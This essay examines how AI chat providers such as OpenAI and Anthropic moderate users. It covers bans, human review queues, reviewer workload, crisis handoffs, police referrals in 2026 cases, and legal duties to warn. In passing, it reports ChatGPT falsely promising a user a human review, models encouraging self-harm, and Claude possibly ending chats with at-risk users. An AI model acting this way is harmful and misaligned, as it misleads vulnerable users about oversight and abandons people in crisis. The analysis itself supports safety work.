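A provider can skip the earlier steps for the most serious violations. OpenAI says it immediately bans accounts that upload or request child sexual abuse material, and reports every case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. But according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*, people who seek this material may get a warning, perhaps a temporary suspension, and permanent removal if they persist. OpenAI may be reserving warnings for ambiguous requests and immediate bans for clear ones, or it may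 have changed its policy.

A warning stage helps only if people see the warning. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that their suspension email mentioned an earlier warning, which they could not find in their inbox. The user's best guess was that the suspension was caused by a chat-moderation bot connected to the account, whose instructions listed what it should delete. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, but it is plausible, because a bot that removes abusive messages has to read them, so its traffic would look much like an abuser's.

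Closing one account can also cut off many people. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models may serve thousands of users through a single account, and one of them could put everyone's access at risk. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers send a unique identifier for each user, scrambled to protect privacy. OpenAI can then trace a violation to one person, and the others are less likely to lose the service.

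#### Finding people who come back

A ban does little if the user can quickly open another account. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones. It doesn't disclose how, presumably because that would help people avoid detection. Online services commonly compare payment cards, phone numbers, devices and network addresses to link accounts.

Attempts to detect new accounts opened by banned users can miss some and wrongly flag other people's. OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. According to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026), a subscriber to the $200-a-month Pro plan complained on 7 November 2026 that OpenAI had wrongly closed their account because of a suspected link to one it had closed before. The subscriber denied ever having had another account. OpenAI upheld the closure about an hour after the appeal.

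The subscriber may be wrong or lying, but false links are bound to happen at this scale. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. If a matching rule wrongly linked one in 100,000 of them to a banned account, it would affect 8,000 people, many of them perhaps relatives or colleagues of a banned user. A provider should therefore respond to a match by checking what the second account has been used for, and close it automatically only when the first ban was for something very serious.

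#### Mistakes in bulk

Some wrongful closures involve no suspicious behaviour. *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users* describes a technical fault that locked out an unknown number of people. OpenAI then began restoring accounts and sorting out lost subscriptions and credits. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student describes what was probably the same fault. The student lost access on 5 June 2026 and saw others get an email admitting that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts incorrectly. The student's appeals had gone unanswered for days.

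The student's study notes and conversations were in the closed account. Another user in 凤凰网's report lost notes and a diary. A service can reduce this harm by letting people who can no longer chat download their own records, unless the records themselves are illegal or dangerous. Someone whose account was closed by mistake would then lose a few days of use instead of years of work, which lowers C without making the ban less effective against an attacker.

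Even a correct ban may only send a dangerous user to a competitor, so a reviewer should decide before the account closes whether anyone outside the company needs to know about the user.

### Cutting off a person in distress

Ending a chat with someone who is suicidal guarantees that the chatbot won't say anything worse in that conversation. Small risks add up over a long exchange. Suppose each reply independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously harmful. The chance of at least one harmful reply is about 2% over 20 replies and 26% over 300. If safeguards weaken as the chat goes on, later replies are even riskier.

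OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help, such as a crisis line, 9% of the time. A chatbot that is always available may also take the place of a friend or a doctor. Interrupting the conversation could then push the person towards someone better able to help.

Ending a chat might leave someone with nobody to confide in, and the service can no longer notice if they are getting worse. They may turn to another chatbot with weaker safeguards, in which case ending the chat hasn't prevented the harmful reply. If OpenAI cut off only one in 100 of the roughly 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be 12,000 people.

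People may also conclude from a restriction that they shouldn't have spoken. In *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user couldn't tell where the line was "when discussing personal trauma and looking for help". OpenAI had sent the user emails threatening a ban but had not answered requests for clarification. Inflection AI's *My account is suspended—what should I do?*, a help page for the chatbot Pi, advises suspended users to avoid "sensitive, harmful, or inappropriate topics". Someone suspended after a conversation about suicide could easily read that as an instruction never to mention it again. OpenAI's current help page is better on this point because it tells users that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself mean their account will be permanently closed.

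These examples and Ni and Yang's comparison with psychotherapy can't show how often cutting people off hurts them, and there is no good evidence that ending chats saves lives. A company could hardly test this by cutting off suicidal users at random, but it could study technical faults like the one in June, which lock people out for reasons that may have nothing to do with their state of mind. With strict privacy protections, OpenAI could compare users who had recently been in distress and lost access with similar users who didn't, and see whether those who came back were doing better or worse. The comparison would leave out people who never came back, which is a serious gap because some of them may have died.

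Until there is such evidence, the decision depends largely on how good the replies are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Not every unsatisfactory response is harmful, and OpenAI measured the reduction itself. But if harmful replies fell by the same proportion, the 26% risk over 300 replies would fall to 6–10%. Ending the chat would then prevent much less harm, while the person would still lose at least as much.

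Better replies therefore strengthen the case for keeping the conversation open. If the model itself becomes dangerous, for instance by agreeing that the user would be better off dead, the service can replace the model or clear its context and still let the person keep writing.

For this reason, Anthropic's exception for imminent risk is the better default, although Claude may not always recognise when it applies. People in despair can be abusive, and if a user has insulted Claude for an hour, Claude may think it is allowed to end the chat even though the user is at risk. Before ending such a chat, Claude could ask directly whether the user is safe.

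The hardest case is the man who asked the car-park question and then added that he doesn't expect to be around next week. If OpenAI's monitor classifies his hour of anger at the manager as a fixation, ChatGPT may end the chat before he sends a message that could reveal what he intends to do. If it does, the closing notice should give him a crisis line and a way to reach a person, and somebody should read the conversation that night.

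## Human review of flagged conversations

Whether a reviewer reads a flagged conversation in time depends on how many others are waiting and which ones reviewers open first. At OpenAI, trained staff make the first assessment. Investigators then examine a limited number of cases with signs of serious harm in depth, rating the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

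The procedure looks sensible, but OpenAI's account of it doesn't include waiting times or staff numbers. The Pulitzer Center describes a team too small to keep up, which suggests that the waits can be long.

OpenAI also relies on reviewers for the alerts it sends parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that these safeguards had not worked. An alert depends on a monitor, a queue, a reviewer and a message to the right parent, and outsiders can't tell which of these has failed.

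### What enters the queue and what comes first

A single message about an overdose should go straight into the review queue, without waiting for more flags to accumulate. Reports from other people should also go straight in, attached to any earlier flags on the same account. OpenAI says automated systems and a trained team review reports about ChatGPT. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested this by sending 20 reports of harmful content that ChatGPT had produced for a test user aged 13, including fictional suicide notes. It received one response, which did not address the content, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Staff may have read the other 19 without replying, but someone reporting a real danger could not tell whether anyone had read their report.

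Reviewers should first open the case where an hour's delay could do the most harm. Suppose one conversation has a 60% chance of involving a small fraud planned for next month, and another has a 5% chance of coming from someone who has just taken an overdose. A queue sorted by the monitor's confidence would put the possible fraud first, and so would a queue sorted by arrival if that conversation came in earlier.

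Software has to estimate urgency before anyone reads the conversation. It can look for a stated time, a named person, a method within reach, or an act already under way. The man who asked about the car park gave a rough deadline when he said he didn't expect to be around next week. Adam Raine's last photograph came with no such words, so the software also needs to use earlier flags.

Reviewers should open the oldest case first among those that are equally urgent. A case that has waited too long should move up an urgency level, because otherwise a steady supply of urgent cases could keep reviewers from ever opening the rest.

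### While the case waits

Each level of urgency needs a review deadline and a temporary response that starts automatically, such as fallback for suspected misuse or a helpline for distress. If nobody opens the case by the deadline, a possible emergency should go to someone on call. A restriction based on weak evidence should lapse, since the user shouldn't lose access because the company is short-staffed.

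The chatbot must not falsely promise a human review, as ChatGPT did to Allan Brooks. An accurate message would say that staff may review the conversation later but nobody is watching it live, and would explain how to reach someone now.

### What the reviewer sees and can decide

Brooks's exchange ran to more than a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers of long conversations therefore need summaries written by software.

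OpenAI uses AI judges to find faults in its models' behaviour across millions of conversations, explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. The same format would suit a summary for a human reviewer, who could check each quotation against the original. Checking matters because OpenAI's safety summaries for ChatGPT scored lower for factual accuracy than for relevance. Besides the summary, the reviewer should see the flagged messages with the text around them, the latest messages, and any earlier flags and decisions on the account.

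The reviewer should be able to dismiss the case and lift the temporary response, extend that response for a fixed time, impose a stricter one, or pass the case to a specialist. Passing it on has to be easy, because a reviewer who has ten minutes and can only clear or punish the user will sometimes guess.

A clinician should review an ambiguous conversation about suicide, and someone trained in threat assessment should review one about violence. A fluent speaker should read any conversation in a language that the monitor handles badly. Two people should agree before the service closes an account over suspected violence or reopens one, since a single reviewer allegedly restored the stalker's account.

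### How many reviewers it takes

At the invented service, the three-flag rule sends about 8,860 conversations a day to review. Of these, 794 are harmful and about 8,060 are harmless, and most of the harmless ones come from people like the crime writer. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 1,480 hours, which is a day's work for 246 people who each read for six hours. If everyone has two days off a week, the service has to employ about 344 reviewers.

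It could cut the work by raising the threshold, reviewing a random sample, or having a second automated reader check each case before a person does. In the table, the second reader passes on only conversations that mention a real person's name and workplace. As before, these appear together in 60% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones.

| What people review | Conversations a day | Reviewers on duty | Harmful conversations reviewed (of 1,000) |
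|---|---|---|---|
| Everything with three flags | 8,860 | 246 | 794 |
| Everything with four flags | 6,470 | 180 | 589 |
| Everything with five flags | 4,070 | 113 | 370 |
| Three flags, after a second automated reader | 880 | 24 | 476 |
| A random tenth of those with three flags | 890 | 25 | 79 |

Raising the threshold is a poor way to reduce staffing. Going from three flags to four requires 66 fewer reviewers but misses 205 more harmful conversations, and it does not improve precision.

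The second automated reader saves far more reviewer time, cutting it from 112 minutes per harmful conversation to about 18. But it drops 318 harmful conversations that had three flags, including every one in which the user never identifies the target. It would also drop most conversations with people in distress, who have no target, so those conversations need a separate check.

A language model could do this job more flexibly, but models differ in how well they recognise a crisis. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a study in which Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher, tested how five chatbots, since replaced by newer versions, answered an increasingly delusional user. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recognised a crisis better as they received more of the conversation, while Grok 4.1 often treated disturbing messages as role-play. The study tested how the models replied to a user,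 not how they reviewed flagged conversations, but a second reader that made Grok's mistake would dismiss flags on people in crisis as well as flags on novelists.

Random sampling does little to protect people, because nine in ten dangerous conversations go unread, but it is useful for measurement. A daily sample of 890 flagged conversations would be enough to estimate the share that are harmful, to within about two percentage points. Sampling is probably best used to check the second reader. If people also read 200 of its rejected conversations each day, they would find about eight harmful ones and could learn what it overlooks. The whole arrangement would need 30 reviewers.

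Another option is a short first look, as in OpenAI's two-stage review. If reviewers spend two minutes on every case and ten more on one in five, the service needs about 98 reviewers. They will tend to miss cases that develop slowly, in which no single passage looks alarming, even though a service adopts cumulative flagging to catch those cases.

Real services face larger numbers. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, more than 1.35 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week if ChatGPT has 900 million users. Spending ten minutes a week on one conversation from each of them would take more than 5,300 reviewers on duty every day. OpenAI also estimated that 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Reviewing their conversations would take another 2,200 reviewers, though the two groups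 may overlap. Even members of OpenAI's well-being council don't know how it reached the psychosis and mania estimate, the Pulitzer Center reports, so outsiders can't work out how many cases a monitor for those signs would send to review.

No company is likely to hire that many reviewers, and it shouldn't have to. Most users in flagged conversations need a good reply and an easy way to reach help, so reviewers should concentrate on cases where a person could do something the model can't.

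### Why delay grows as reviewers get busier

The 246 reviewers in the example have no spare time. If one is ill or the flags rise by 1%, cases start to pile up. With 234 reviewers, about 5% too few, the backlog grows by more than 430 cases a day. After a month, a new case in an unsorted queue would wait about a day and a half.

Spare capacity also determines how quickly a service recovers from a surge in flags. Suppose a widely reported shooting doubles the flags for one day and leaves 8,860 extra cases. A team with 5% more capacity than it normally needs takes about 20 days to clear them, while a team with 20% more takes five.

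Small specialist teams are more fragile, because a few long cases can occupy everyone. For one specialist, a standard formula gives the average wait:

average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average time a case takes and ρ is the share of the specialist's time already occupied. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and vary widely in length. If a case takes an hour on average, people wait four hours for a specialist who is busy 80% of the time, nine hours at 90%, and 19 hours at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% adds only 5% of the specialist's day in work but more than doubles the wait, because there is hardly any free time left to catch up.

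Sorting cases by urgency greatly shortens the wait for urgent ones. Suppose urgent cases take up 10% of the specialist's time and other cases 85%. If the specialist always takes an urgent case next, the average wait for urgent cases falls from 19 hours to about one, while the average wait for other cases rises from 19 hours to 21. If the specialist also interrupts a routine case when an urgent one arrives, the average urgent wait falls to about seven minutes. These reductions depend on the software recognising that a case is urgent.

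### How well people judge what they read

A reviewer's verdict is also uncertain. In *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (2018), Shing, Nair, Zirikly and colleagues had people rate the suicide risk of Reddit users from their posts, on a four-level scale. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 among experts and 0.55 among crowd workers. In *Ex Machina* (2017), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon found an alpha of 0.45 among crowd workers judging personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions.

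These results support sending ambiguous suicide cases to clinicians. But the experts didn't know what later happened to the Reddit users, so they could have agreed on assessments that were wrong.

When reviewers override many flags, the flags may be bad or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. A service has to look at each type of flag to find out which. Nanji, Slight, Seger and colleagues examined about 157,000 medication alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Clinicians overrode 52.6% of the alerts, and the researchers judged only about half of those overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies.

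Repetition seems to make this worse. In a 2017 study of alert fatigue in primary care, Ancker, Edwards, Nosal and colleagues found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. The effect may be weaker in a review team, because reading flags is a reviewer's whole job, while doctors get reminders in the middle of other work. Still, a reviewer at the invented service would open 36 conversations a day and find about three harmful ones.

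People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Conversations aren't images, but suppose reviewers missed harmful conversations at similar rates. If they reviewed every conversation that had three flags, they would recognise about 667 of the 794 harmful ones. If they reviewed only those the second automated reader passed on, just over half of which are harmful, they would recognise about 443 of 476. Using the second reader would therefore reduce detections by 224, compared with 318 if reviewers made no errors.

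A service can measure how often reviewers miss a dangerous case by adding conversations with known answers to the queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Reviewers would also find dangerous cases more often. The service needs to remove the test cases before anyone acts on them.

Reviewers may also defer to the monitor. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists judged 82% of the mammograms correctly when the AI rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

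A label such as "violence, 94%" could influence a reviewer's judgement, especially near the end of a shift, so reviewers should record a first judgement before they see the score. The score can still decide the order of the queue, and a large gap between it and the reviewer's judgement is a good reason to ask a second person. Hiding the score doesn't remove all the influence, since reviewers still know the conversation was flagged.

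### What the work does to reviewers

The best-known accounts of harm come from people in Kenya who labelled disturbing text to train OpenAI's filters. They worked for the outsourcing company Sama and told Time that they read 150 to 250 passages a day, while Sama put the expected number at about 70, according to Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health*. Counselling was reportedly available, but the workers described lasting emotional harm that it could not deal with.

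TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* profiles one of them, Mathenge, whose team grew withdrawn as it read descriptions of incest and bestiality. OpenAI believed it was paying $12.50 an hour for each contractor, but Mathenge says he and his colleagues got about $1, and sometimes less. These accounts suggest that a company that outsources the work may not know how the people doing it are treated, though they can't show how common the harm was.

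Reviewing live conversations may be easier than labelling old text because the reviewer can sometimes help, but it may also be harder because speed matters. A reviewer who opens a suicidal user's conversation nine hours late may wonder whether the user is still alive, and may never find out.

Shorter reading shifts reduce the amount of disturbing text each reviewer reads, which counselling doesn't, but they cost money. Under the three-flag rule, the service needs 369 reviewers if they read for four hours a day, instead of 246 if they read for six. A better second reader would help for less money, provided the service doesn't then give each reviewer only the worst cases all day. Reviewers should also be able to hand a conversation to someone else, without explaining why, if it resembles something in their own lives.

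### Who may read a private chat

Under the three-flag rule, reviewers would read about 2.9 million harmless conversations a year. The second automated reader would cut that to about 150,000, which would protect privacy as well as save time. The harm to each person is hard to estimate. A crime writer may not care, but someone who has described being abused may feel exposed even if the reviewer is sympathetic.

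In July 2025, Sam Altman said conversations with AI should have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist, according to Smith (2025). He was worried about courts forcing OpenAI to hand over chats. A month later, OpenAI disclosed its human review and police referrals. Al-Sibai describes the anger that followed and notes that OpenAI had placed the news in the middle of a long blog post.

Therapists in many places may or must break confidentiality to act on a serious threat, but they usually tell patients about such exceptions at the start. A chat service should likewise explain its exceptions to confidentiality in plain words, before a user's first personal conversation.

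Techdirt says that demands for OpenAI to take responsibility for deaths like Adam Raine's pushed the company into spying on users by scanning their conversations. Fear of lawsuits could lead a company to review and report too much. But if the Raines are right that nobody acted on the flags on Adam's conversations, he lost some of his privacy without being protected.

People also read chats for reasons other than safety. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that humans read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. Safety review is easier to justify because it may prevent a death and requires reading that particular conversation. Companies can usually improve a model using volunteers, invented examples or text with the personal details removed. A company that gives both kinds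 of work to the same team, or reuses safety cases as training material without asking, makes it harder for users to accept safety review.

OpenAI says its safety reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and are bound by confidentiality. A service can easily add other protections, such as logging every conversation a reviewer opens and questioning any that didn't come from the queue. It can delete its copy of a dismissed case after a short period, keeping only the decision and the reason. It can also hide the user's name and contact details during the first review. A reviewer can judge the car-park conversation without knowing who wrote it, and needs the man's name only if someone has to reach him or warn the manager.

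## Bringing in crisis services, family or the police

The amount of evidence needed for a handoff depends on who receives the case. Crisis line staff know nothing about the user until the user calls, while the police may have read weeks of messages before they visit. The table shows how handoffs work at OpenAI.

| Recipient | Who makes contact | Who checks the case first | What the recipient learns |
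|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | The user | Nobody | Whatever the user chooses to say |
| Parent of a teenager with a linked account | OpenAI | A trained reviewer | That there are signs of acute distress, but not the chats |
| Trusted contact of an adult | OpenAI, after telling the user that it may do so | A trained reviewer | That self-harm came up in a worrying way, but not the chats |
| Police | OpenAI | Trained reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | In two cases from 2026, the user's messages, apparently without ChatGPT's replies |

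### Crisis lines

When a chatbot refers someone to a crisis line, it usually shows only a number. The user then has to leave the chat, call or text, wait for an answer and explain everything again to a stranger. A service could remove some of these steps by adding a button that opens a text chat with a counsellor or, if the user agrees, by sending the counsellor a short summary. Hospitals sometimes use a "warm handoff", in which the first helper stays until the next one has taken over. A chatbot could similarly keep the conversation going until the user confirms that a counsellor has answered.

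Many people who are given a crisis line number don't use it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested this on Koko, a mental health app, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform for Increasing the Use of Crisis Services*. A classifier picked out users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app gave them crisis referrals. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the referrals. The most common reasons for not using them were that people "just want to chat" or that their thoughts were too intense.

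Some users, chosen at random, also got a short automated exchange about what was stopping them from using crisis services. Among those who answered a follow-up some hours later, this group used the services 23% more than the others. The figure is uncertain because only 41.3% answered, and people in the worst state may have been the least likely to. But a chatbot can easily ask users the same question.

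If someone fears that calling 988, the US national crisis line, will bring the police, the chatbot can tell them that fewer than 2% of calls need a connection to emergency services, according to the US agency that oversees the line.

The evidence that calling a crisis hotline helps is encouraging but limited. Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) found in *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* that suicidal callers were less intent on dying at the end of the call than at the start. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have felt better without the call.

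### Parents and trusted contacts

Parents who link their account to their teenager's can't read the teenager's chats. When OpenAI alerts them to possible signs of acute distress, it uses email, text message, push notification or all three, and shares only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

A parent can be the cause of the distress. If a teenager has written that a parent hits them, alerting that parent could make things worse. The reviewer should be able to withhold the alert and look for another adult or a child protection service to contact.

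ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets adults choose who may be alerted if they have a mental health crisis. OpenAI announced it on 7 May 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. According to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the feature is available in most countries but only on personal accounts, so it doesn't cover someone who confides in ChatGPT through an employer's account.

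When the monitor detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them first. A small, specially trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the team is concerned, the contact gets a brief message with the general reason, a request to check in with the user and a link to expert advice.

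Even a human review completed within an hour can come too late in a suicidal crisis. Simon, Swann and colleagues (2001), in *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, interviewed 153 young people in Houston who had survived nearly lethal attempts. About a quarter said they had acted within five minutes of deciding to. A monitor will help more people if it flags the weeks of distress that may come before such a decision.

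Warning the user first is fair, and it may lead them to call the contact themselves. But users can remove their contact at any time, so someone who has made up their mind could presumably remove the contact before the alert goes out. OpenAI could let people choose, while they are well, whether a removal takes effect immediately or after a day.

The message may also be too vague for the contact to tell whether to phone tomorrow or drive over now. The reviewer could say how urgent the case seems without revealing anything the user wrote.

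OpenAI does not appear to have published how many adults have named a contact or how many alerts it has sent. It may be able to meet the one-hour target only if few people sign up. If 5% of the 1.35 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week had a contact, reviewers could have up to 67,500 cases a week to read, each within an hour. The feature also can't help people who have nobody to name, and they may be the ones who rely most on a chatbot.

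### OpenAI's test for calling the police

OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It doesn't define "imminent" or "credible". Presumably a risk is credible if the user seems to mean it and could do it, and imminent if waiting for more evidence might mean acting too late.

OpenAI has loosened its referral criteria, so the user no longer has to state the target, the means and the timing. The man with the car-park question has a likely target and has hinted at a time, but he hasn't mentioned a weapon or threatened anyone. A reviewer who needed all three would have to dismiss his case, while one using the newer criteria could refer it. Flexible criteria catch more people like him, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether two reviewers would treat him the same way.

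OpenAI says it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo notes that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no figure for any earlier quarter. With about 900 million weekly users, 200 referrals is roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, or some 300 times as many per quarter. US law requires those reports, and an illegal image is much clearer evidence than an angry message.

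OpenAI also wrote that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports. One was about an arrest in Brazil in June, before the quarter began, so it isn't evidence of how the 200 referrals turned out. The company's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, but OpenAI has not promised to include referrals by country or their outcomes.

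### The arrests of 2026

The most detailed account of an OpenAI referral comes from Florida. In March 2026, Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs, began writing to ChatGPT about a girlfriend who had just left him. He soon began writing about raping and killing her, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises a USA Today report. He wrote that he would wait for her with flowers in her gym's car park and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself.

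OpenAI's reviewers read the flagged chats, and the company reported Zhou to the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff. Detectives compared them with screenshots of texts the woman had saved, found the threat credible and arrested him on 29 May, about six days after receiving the records, according to ifeng's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). Her screenshots confirmed the threat much better than more chat messages would have, because they showed what he was doing to her outside the chat.

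The chats were less reliable about his weapons. Zhou told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said Zhou owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). On 13 August he pleaded guilty to three felonies in a deal that spared him prison and a felony conviction. He got eight years' probation, including two years of electronic monitoring.

Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that in March the man threatened to kill his ex-girlfriend "by the end of this month". If that is right, his deadline had passed about two months before the arrest. The published accounts don't give the date OpenAI contacted the FBI, so it is unclear who was slow, or whether OpenAI acted only after later messages.

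A 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His alleged motive was to avoid paying child support (Correio Braziliense, 2026). OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the case then went to the state police. They arrested him on 19 June, one day before the planned date, according to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*. The warning could have come too late if any of these offices had held it until after the weekend. OpenAI has promised Canada direct contacts with Canadian police, so warnings there would pass through fewer offices.

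A court released the farmer after 54 days with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read the records in Zhou's case said they, too, contained only Zhou's side. The officer saw signs of rehearsal and planning in them, not just vague venting.

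ChatGPT's replies could change what such messages mean. A sentence that reads like a plan may be the user's answer to a leading question, or part of a story the chatbot proposed. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) examines whether chats can serve as evidence in Brazil and reports that experts raised the need for the full context. OpenAI should hand over both sides of the exchange. Leaving out the replies also spares the company questions about what ChatGPT wrote, whether or not it left them out for that reason.

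Anthropic's reports to the police have led to one known arrest. On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*). The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested him.

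An Anthropic spokesperson called this the company's process "working as intended". But more than three and a half days passed between the message and the report. If the threat was credible enough to report to the police on Tuesday, it probably already was on Saturday.

About six weeks after the San Francisco case, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude early one morning that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to her arrest report, Anthropic's monitor flagged the messages, staff reviewed them and the company alerted the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. The sheriff said she had used Claude like a "diary", according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins,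 2026). Anthropic had not confirmed its role when Tech Times UK covered the case on 5 October in *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

The charge raises the question of whether a private chat falls under Florida's law, which covers threats sent in a way that allows another person to see them. A private diary is unlikely to qualify, but a chat might because company staff can read it. If so, the staff review meant to protect the public also helps make a private outburst a crime.

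In both cases the user named a target and claimed to have a gun, so neither shows how Anthropic handles anything less explicit. Brinsa found that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly or by what threshold. Publishing a precise list of trigger phrases would help people evade the monitor, but the number of cases Anthropic refers and how long it takes would be of almost no use to them.

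### Why self-harm is handled differently

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI did not refer suicidal adults to the police. That policy appears unchanged, since OpenAI's statements from April and May 2026 describe police referrals only for harm to others. For self-harm, they describe crisis services and trusted contacts.

Teenagers may be an exception. Altman wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

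The main argument for the distinction is that a threatened person usually doesn't know about the danger, so they can't avoid it. Zhou had told ChatGPT that his former girlfriend was unaware of his threats. A suicidal user knows about the danger and can accept or refuse help. But that argument is weaker in an acute crisis, when a person may be unable to judge what they need. Axios points out that a human therapist would have to report a client who was a danger to herself.

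If OpenAI sent the police to 1% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning, officers would make 13,500 visits a week. By comparison, Facebook, which does alert emergency services about suicidal posts, said in late 2018 that it had helped them reach about 3,500 people in a year.

A narrow exception would still make sense. If an adult writes that they have just taken an overdose and then stops replying, a helpline number is useless and a trusted contact may be asleep. Calling an ambulance is then worth the loss of privacy, if the company can work out where the person is.

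### What the law requires and allows

Arguments about whether AI companies must warn anyone usually start with a case about therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

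In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many states adopted some version of this duty, while others only permit a warning. The police had already spoken to the patient, Prosenjit Poddar, before he killed Tatiana Tarasoff, which is a reason not to treat a police report as the end of the matter.

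The argument for extending the duty to AI companies is that they may know as much about a threat as a therapist would. Once a reviewer has read a plan to kill a named person, the company may be the only one able to warn the victim. People may also confide in a chatbot much as they would in a therapist.

However, US law generally doesn't require anyone to control another person's conduct, or warn others about it, without a special relationship, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has nothing like a therapist's relationship with each of them. A therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge the danger, while a reviewer has only the text of a conversation. A duty based on what the company knows could also backfire by rewarding companies that don't look for signs of danger. A duty based on what it should have known would avoid that problem, but would push companies to monitor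 everyone and report too much.

Federal law allows companies to report emergencies, whether or not they have a duty to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars online services from revealing the contents of users' messages. It makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury to "any person" requires disclosure without delay. "Any person" includes the user, so OpenAI could legally report suicidal adults in such emergencies but chooses not to.

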